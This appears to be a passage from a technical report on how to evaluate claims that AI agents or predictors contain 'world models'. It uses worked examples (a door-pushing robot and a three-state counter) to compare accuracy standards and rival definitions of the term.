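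Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 6 openings in 20 pushes" covers 60,460 different sequences of results, but the agent only needs to choose between two sequences, a certain number of successes in a row or a certain number of failures in a row. Richens and colleagues used goals like these in their experiments. At the door, a perfect robot would try for two failures in a row (probability $0.65^2 = 0.42$) rather than one success (0.35), but for one success rather than three failures in a row ($0.65^3 = 0.27$). These two choices alone show that the door opens between 31.8% and 38.2% of the time.

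### Changed environments instead of new goals

Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024 about agents that cope with changes in their environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill a room that is already cold. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what causes what.

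In this theorem, the agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the rest of the environment. Researchers intervene by fixing or altering one of the environment's variables, or by hiding some of what the agent observes, and they tell the agent about each change. If the agent's results stay close to the best possible after every intervention, its choices are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. If its results are always the best possible, its choices are enough to work out the model exactly, except in unusual cases such as when two effects cancel out.

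The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient who has one of two conditions. Treatment B cures 60% of patients with the second condition and none with the first, while treatment A works only on the first, at an unknown rate $q$. The researchers vary the probability $\alpha$ of the first condition and tell the doctor its value. If she switches from B to A at $\alpha = 0.4$, the two treatments must be equally likely to cure the patient at that point, so $0.4q = 0.6 \times 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$.

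One could object that this theorem assumes most of what it proves, because an agent that responds correctly to every announced change in the causes in its environment already seems to understand those causes. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about experiments that edit a network's activations and check that its behaviour changes to match. They argue that requiring good behaviour after such edits amounts to assuming a causal model from the start.

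The 2025 theorem avoids this by keeping the environment fixed and changing only the goals. It assumes competence, which is easier to measure, but its conclusion is weaker. Suppose a warehouse's temperature and humidity always change together from one moment to the next. The transition probabilities show how the pair changes, but usually not which drives the other. An agent could therefore perform perfectly on every goal in the warehouse and still not know what would happen if someone installed a dehumidifier. So coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals.

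### Whether the model belongs to the agent or the observer

In the door example, the observer chose the goals, worked out the binomial distribution and converted the switching point into a probability. The robot only pushed or waited. One might conclude that the observer built the model and the robot supplied data for it, as the barograph's roll of paper does for a forecasting program.

This objection applies to some interpretations of agents. An observer can credit any successful regulator with true beliefs by listing, for each of its internal states, the environment states from which it would keep succeeding, and saying that the regulator believes the environment is in one of them. As long as the regulator succeeds, the environment is always in a state on the current list, so these "beliefs" stay true as things change. The wedge has only one internal state, and it "believes" that the wind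 is not strong enough to move it. The observer must already know how the environment works to draw up the lists, so the knowledge in them comes from the observer.

Richens and colleagues' procedure needs no such knowledge. It is the same for every agent and every environment, and its only input is the agent's choices. If the door had opened 60% of the time, the observer would have asked the same questions and arrived at a different number only because the robot chose differently. The experiments support this reply, since the observer seems to recover the agents' mistakes as well as their knowledge. By contrast, a complicated decoder fitted to a network's activations may do some of the modelling itself, as critics of the first Othello experiment suspected.

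The reply shows that the information is in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it as a model. For the 20 pushes, the robot might contain only a table with 21 entries, one for each $k$ from 0 to 20, with "wait" for the first seven and "push" for the other fourteen. The point where the entries change records the probability, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer records the temperature, but nothing in the robot would calculate what is likely to happen when it pushes the door. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but make no claim that the agent plans with it or about what the agent knows. Levine makes a similar point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open whether the agent represents the causal model internally at all.

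The theorem implies that a network's activations must contain the information too, because they determine its choices. But the observer may have to run the network on thousands of goals to extract it, and the simple decoder that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require is not guaranteed to find it.

The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as part of the agent. The robot could telephone the door's manufacturer whenever it receives a goal, ask how often the door opens and act on the answer. The choices of the robot and the manufacturer together would then reveal the probability, although the robot itself never stores it. Whether to count the manufacturer as part of the agent is the same decision that Wolpert leaves open when he allows the user to be part of an inference device.

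The proof also doesn't show that a capable agent "must have learned" its model. An engineer who knew the probability could write the 21 entries by hand, or one who hadn't checked it could copy them from another robot and happen to be right. A robot with these entries would make the same choices even if the door opened 60% of the time, so in Wolpert's terms it would be right only because $U$ contained no worlds with such a door. To show that the robot learned about this door, we would need evidence that training it with a different door would have changed its choices.

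Richens and colleagues hope that their procedure will let people extract models from AI agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. But the procedure returns a number for any agent, competent or not. A robot that always pushed first would yield an estimate of 0.025 for every door in the warehouse. So the supervisors need independent evidence that the agent is competent. If they get it by watching the robot attempt these goals many times, they could just count how often the door opens. The procedure saves them work only if they can treat the agent's record at other tasks as evidence that it will choose well on these.

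## Which standard fits which claim about a learned system

An agent's or predictor's record of success supports some claims about it but not others. A predictor can pass one test of inference and fail a slightly stricter one, and its score can depend mostly on who chooses the inputs. The following example is new to this report and small enough to check by hand.

### A predictor that always expects no change

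A counter has three states, 0, 1 and 2. The action "stay" leaves it where it is, and "step" moves it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0. A predictor receives the current state, the action and the question "will the next state be $q$?". It always predicts no change, so it answers yes exactly when $q$ is the current state. All states and all questions are equally likely, whatever the action.

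Each combination of state, action and question is one possible world, which makes 18. Six of them start from state 0:

| Action | Next state | "Will it be 0?" | "Will it be 1?" | "Will it be 2?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0 | yes (right) | no (right) | no (right) |
| step | 1 | yes (wrong) | no (wrong) | no (right) |

The other two states follow the same pattern, so the predictor is right in all nine "stay" worlds and in three of the nine "step" worlds.

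Suppose a setup chooses the state, the action and the question. An operator can get a correct answer to "will it be 2?" by setting the counter to 2, choosing "stay" and asking that question. The same method works for 0 and 1, so the predictor weakly infers the next state. Each question has a setup with an expected agreement of 1, so the covariance accuracy is $(1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1$.

Strong inference requires a correct answer for every state, action and probe. If the counter is at 0 and the action is "step", the true answers to the three questions are no, yes and no, but the predictor answers yes, no and no. The operator can still get a correct yes for "will it be 1?" by typing "will it be 0?", and a correct no for "will it be 0?" by typing either of the other questions. The predictor therefore passes only because the operator can type a different question from the one being scored. If the two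 questions must match, the predictor fails at all three "step" inputs.

Now let chance choose the state and the action. If "stay" occurs 95% of the time, the predictor is right about the next state with probability 0.95. It does slightly better on yes/no questions, because after a step it still gets one question in three right:

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.967$$

If setups choose only the question, each probe's expected agreement is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one, or $0.967 - 0.033 = 0.933$. All three probes have the same expected agreement, so the covariance accuracy is also $0.933$. With even actions, the yes/no accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.667$ and the covariance accuracy is $0.667 - 0.333 = 0.333$.

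| How often "stay" occurs | 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state right | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Yes/no answers right | 0.967 | 0.667 | 0.367 |
| Covariance accuracy, if setups choose only the question | 0.933 | 0.333 | 0.933 |
| Peirce's measure, with the question fixed | 0.925 | 0.25 | −0.425 |

A device that always answers no also gets 0.667 of its yes/no answers right and has a covariance accuracy of 0.333. With even actions, those two scores can't distinguish the predictor from this device, whose answers carry no information about the counter. Peirce's measure can, because it gives the always-no device a score of 0.

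In the last column, the predictor is almost always wrong about the next state, yet its covariance accuracy is back at 0.933. When nearly every action is a step, a yes to "will it be 0?" reliably indicates that the next state will be 1, and this raises the score, as it did with the crossed wire.

### One term for several claims

Which of these results counts as success depends on what someone has claimed about the predictor, and calling it a "world model" doesn't specify the claim. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of system that go by the name, including models of how an environment responds to actions, video generators, and engines for producing training data. They distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of the term. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what would happen if an agent took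 certain actions, and how good the outcome would be. In the broad sense, it is anything that predicts or generates future states of the world. The no-change predictor is a world model only in the broad sense, because its forecast is the same for both actions.

People disagree about whether programs that generate video from text are world models. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) counts them as one kind, "renderers", though it says they have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. But a paper described by The Decoder places text-to-video generation, code generation and web search outside "the core tasks of world models". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had presented his company's video generator Veo as a step towards world models.

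There is a similar disagreement about whether systems that choose actions count as world models. World Labs calls these systems planners and counts them as world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner as a separate component that consults the world model. World Labs, which makes a generator of three-dimensional environments, argues that a third kind of world model, the simulator, matters most.

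Chu and colleagues sort systems by what they can do. A "Predictor" forecasts one step ahead accurately under the conditions it was trained in. A "Simulator" must also stay usable over long sequences, change its forecasts sensibly when the action changes, and follow the laws of its domain. An "Evolver" revises its model when its forecasts keep failing. The no-change predictor could qualify as a Predictor where changes are rare, but not as a Simulator. The lowest level is ambiguous, because they reserve "world model" for systems that can answer questions about interventions, yet allow Predictors that ignore actions.

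Other definitions concern what is inside the system. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, made with limited computing power. It treats generation and simulation as by-products of good compression. It also requires a world model to handle data from every kind of sense, which would exclude every network in the Othello experiments. Li and colleagues point out that a network may not meet their criteria for containing a world model even if its designers call it one.

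Several of the surveys criticize this confusion. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two usages of "world model". The narrow one, from reinforcement learning, means a learned rule for how states change together with a predictor of rewards, while the wider one includes causal and counterfactual reasoning. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) objects that many tasks fit the usual formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) distinguishes three senses of the term and finds that none of them supplies everything needed for a fair comparison with ordinary robot controllers. Researchers rarely give models that respond to actions standard scores for the quality of what they generate, and they rarely run the models that have such scores in a loop with a robot.

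The proposed remedies also differ. *WorldFoundry* (2026) offers yet another definition, which combines tracking the environment's state, simulating it forward and responding to actions. A preprint with the same title as Zidan and colleagues' survey, *World Models* (2026), sorts systems by a "functional contract" instead of by architecture. Yu and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state which decisions a model is for. Specifying a system's job seems more promising than adding another definition, because people who disagree about the term can still agree on whether the system does that job. Most of the claims these people want to make fall into four kinds.

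### "It answers these questions"

The most modest claim is that a system can answer certain questions, and weak inference seems well suited to it. Failing this standard is informative, because if no setup guarantees a correct answer to some question, no amount of user skill will help. Meeting it can help an informed user. For example, someone who knows that the no-change predictor ignores the action can rely on it whenever she has chosen "stay".

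But people who hear this claim will expect right answers whenever they ask the questions, not only when they have arranged for the answers to be right. Wolpert remarks that a device counts as weakly inferring something even if it is right "by accident". A better standard is infallibility on a list of questions across a stated set of worlds. The no-change predictor meets this standard for all three questions if the set includes only "stay", and for none of the questions if the set includes "step".

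The list also needs some questions whose correct answer differs between worlds. After either action, the predictor correctly answers no when asked whether the counter will move back by one place. But the counter never moves back, so a device that always answers no would do equally well. Wolpert's physical knowledge excludes this kind of success by requiring, for each value, a correct yes in some worlds and a correct no in others.

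This standard suits a system with a fixed set of questions, such as an instrument. A claim about a chatbot needs more care, because the same question can be worded in many ways and can follow many different conversations. Each combination of wording and prior conversation is a different setup, and correct answers in one don't guarantee correct answers in the others.

### "It reproduces this process"

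The claim that a system reproduces a process means that it gets the output right for every input in some range. The appropriate standard is strong inference with the question fixed, because the no-change predictor passes ordinary strong inference. The fixed-question standard doesn't depend on how common each input is, so a system can't make up for failing at "step" by succeeding at "stay", even if steps are rare.

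It is therefore the natural standard for anyone who wants to choose actions. Someone who only watches the counter, and can't see which button the operator presses, should say that there is a 95% chance of no change. Given what she knows, no forecast could be better. For the person at the buttons, this forecast is useless:

$$P(\text{no change}) = 0.95 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{no change} \mid do(\text{step})) = 0$$

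The notation $do(\text{step})$ means someone sets the action from outside. Yu and colleagues argue that models for decision-making must get probabilities given $do(\text{step})$ right, and that a model can predict likely futures well without doing so.

Strong inference tests interventions only if the set of possible worlds, $U$, includes them. Suppose the counter sometimes jams, and the operator presses "step" only when a lamp shows that it is free to move. If she follows this rule in every world in $U$, every step moves the counter, and a predictor that always predicts movement after a step passes at every input. It would still be wrong if a newcomer ignored the lamp and pressed "step" while the counter was jammed. The definition requires the action to have the same value in every world with a given setup, but it doesn't require anyone to have set that value regardless of the lamp. A claim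 about interventions therefore needs a $U$ that includes worlds in which someone sets the action regardless of the lamp.

Noise is a more serious difficulty. If a step fails at random 10% of the time, nobody can guarantee what the next state will be. Even a predictor that contains the exact rule and the exact chance of failure doesn't strongly infer the next state, but it would be absurd to conclude that it fails to reproduce the process. The solution is to require the system's stated probability of each next state to be close to the true one, for every state and action.

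Checking that can take many trials. If the counter is deterministic and the predictor always gives the same answer to the same input and question, 18 trials cover every case. If a step succeeds 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 trials for each of the three "step" inputs.

The stated range should also include the length of the sequences, because a system can reproduce single steps without reproducing whole sequences. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step, and never recovers from a mistake, has a 60.5% chance of getting through 50 steps without one. Yu and colleagues distinguish tests in which a model predicts from a true history from tests in which it has to continue from its own predictions. They report that many models do well in the first kind of test but much worse in the second.

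### "It predicts well in these conditions"

Most published scores support a claim about average performance under a particular distribution, which is often enough. If steps occur 5% of the time, a clerk who never touches the buttons and only has to guess each evening where the counter will be in the morning can use the no-change predictor and do well. Average accuracy is also robust to noise and can be estimated from a random sample.

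Such a claim should specify the distribution, the score and a baseline. The same predictor in the same conditions could be 95% or 97% accurate, depending on whether it has to predict the next state or answer yes/no questions. Covariance accuracy is a poor choice for this claim because it doesn't hold the question fixed, as the 5% column shows. If a system states probabilities, a proper scoring rule is better.

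An average score is a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. A random test of 20 actions from the distribution with 95% "stay" has a 36% chance of containing no steps, in which case the no-change predictor would get a perfect score. If one action in a thousand were a step, a test of 1,000 actions would have a 37% chance of containing none. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the most important events in physical systems, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A test drawn from the same data would probably miss them too.

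More testing helps as long as the conditions stay the same. 2,995 independent trials without a mistake give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But if an operator starts pressing "step" half the time, the trials no longer support that figure.

The conditions often change because someone uses the predictor. Suppose a model is right about 999 of the 1,000 actions open to a robot, and wrongly predicts a spectacular result for the remaining one. On randomly chosen actions, the model is right 99.9% of the time, but a planner that picks the action with the best predicted result will choose the mispredicted one every time. Yu and colleagues treat this as an established problem in reinforcement learning, where planners favour actions whose results the model overestimates. They recommend measuring the problem directly, and find that recent work on generative world models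 rarely does so. Accuracy averaged over random actions can't support a claim that the model is good for planning, even in the same environment.

### Requiring high accuracy at every input

A standard between the guarantee and the average would allow a few mistakes at each input but not let common inputs compensate for rare ones. Let $R$ be the stated range of inputs, $S$ the input and $T$ the output. For some small tolerance $\varepsilon$, require

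$$P\big(Y = \delta_\gamma(T) \mid S = s,\; Q = \delta_\gamma(T)\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } s \in R \text{ and every } \gamma$$

This takes the worst case over inputs, as Wolpert's worst-probe score does over questions. For the counter, the input is the state together with the action. If $R$ includes "step", the no-change predictor gets 0 on two of the three questions at every "step" input, no matter how often steps occur. If $R$ includes only "stay", it gets 1.

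If a step in a noisy system fails 10% of the time, even the best yes/no answer to "will it be 1?" from state 0 is right only 90% of the time, so no predictor could meet a tolerance of 5%. The tolerance should therefore be relative to the best any predictor could do at that input, much as Richens and colleagues measure an agent's failure rate against a perfect agent's. Alternatively, the standard could limit the error in the predictor's stated probabilities.

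The strongest reason to adopt this standard, which limits error at every input, is that someone or something other than the tester will choose the inputs, such as an attacker, a planner that exploits errors, or a customer with unusual needs. A limit on average error can fail when the mix of inputs changes, for example when people press "step" more often, but a limit at every input still holds.

The main difficulty is testing. 2,995 trials without a failure are enough to show that the average failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing the same for each of the 18 combinations of input and question separately would take 53,910. Testing a single question at each of the 4,580 intersections in the taxi experiments would take about 13.7 million, even if the taxi's earlier route and destination made no difference. Nobody can test every possible camera image, so testers have to assume that similar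 images get similar answers, and an attacker will look for images where that assumption is false.

A version that takes less work groups the inputs and requires high accuracy in each group. For the counter, separate accuracy figures for "stay" and "step" would expose the failure immediately, because the predictor gets the next state wrong the first time anyone presses "step". This method works well if someone thinks of the right groups, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that nobody suspected.

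A standard that covers too much also makes the system learn things it doesn't need. For example, a kitchen robot would have to use some of its capacity to predict the pattern of light on the wall. Yu and colleagues point out that a model can support good planning without being accurate everywhere, and that a model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere. One solution is to weigh errors by their effect on decisions. Suppose a predictor wrongly predicts that a step from 1 leads to 1 instead of 2. Someone who bets only on whether the next state will be 0 loses nothing from this error, but she could lose money if she bets two steps ahead, because the second step would take the counter to 0. The more goals a model has to serve, the fewer errors are harmless, so only people who know in advance what the model is for can use this solution to reduce what it has to learn.

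Finally, the standard's value depends on how $R$ is chosen. A developer who finds a failure can always remove that input from the range and report a perfect result on the rest. This may be honest, as when a thermometer's maker says that it works between −20 and 50 degrees. But the range has to be fixed before the test, and users need to be able to tell when they have left it, which rules out a range like "ordinary use" that nobody can check.

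### "It contains a model"

If the claim that a system contains a model is a claim about how it works, none of the standards so far can establish it, because a table of correct answers can pass them all. But the counter shows that the objection to tables is too broad. A table that lists the outcome of every sequence of 20 actions from every state needs 3,145,728 rows and doesn't cover a twenty-first action. A table with one row for each combination of state and action needs only six rows, and looking up each new state in turn gives the result of a sequence of any length. This smaller table is, by any structural account, a model of the counter.

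The no-change predictor also fails a structural test. Suppose it stores the state it receives and never changes it, whatever the action. A map from the counter's states to the stored states can preserve how they change only if it sends 0 and 1 to the same stored state, because "step" turns 0 into 1 but leaves the stored state unchanged. The same is true of 1 and 2. The only homomorphism therefore sends all three states to a single one, and every system has a homomorphism of that kind.

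Yet this predictor would do well on the tests researchers used on the Othello networks. Its stored state is easy to decode and always matches the counter's present state. If someone edits it from 0 to 2, the forecast changes from 0 to 2, so the rest of the predictor uses it. By Li and colleagues' criteria, the predictor has a causal world model of the present state, although not a "learned" one, because the state was already in the input. This verdict is consistent with their definition, which deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. But someone who hears that the predictor "contains a causal world model" will probably assume it represents what the buttons do.

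To test for a model of the process, one would edit the stored state and then choose an action. The predictor should forecast the correct next state for every combination of stored state and action in the claimed range. With the stored state set to 2 and the action "step", a predictor that had the counter's rule would forecast 0, but this one forecasts 2.

Decoding has its own weaknesses as evidence. Li and colleagues mention a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change smoothly. If the state of such a system takes $n$ numbers to describe, $2n + 1$ successive readings of a single quantity will usually contain a distorted copy of the whole state. A network that has only stored its recent inputs may therefore seem to have inferred the hidden state. Researchers also differ on how accurate a decoder has to be. Some accept any result well above chance, which a network could produce even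 if it relied on its model only some of the time.

A correct internal model doesn't guarantee correct answers, since the taxi network trained on random routes seems to have had a good map and still made navigation errors. A competent agent, in turn, may not have a model that a simple decoder could find. Evidence about structure and tests of performance therefore can't replace each other.

A defensible claim that a learned system has a world model would name the variable the system represents, the kind of decoder that recovers it, the inputs on which the decoder works, and the outputs that change when someone edits the representation. If a general-purpose system has only "local" world models, a result about board games wouldn't show that it has a model of traffic.

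The best reason for people who care only about correct answers to go to this trouble is that they can't test every case. Nobody can try all 3,145,728 combinations of a starting state and 20 actions with each of the three questions. But if we could show that a predictor handles every sequence by repeatedly applying one fixed rule to a stored state, we would need to check the rule at only six inputs. The evidence that the predictor answers correctly on untested sequences would then be as strong as the evidence that it always works this way.
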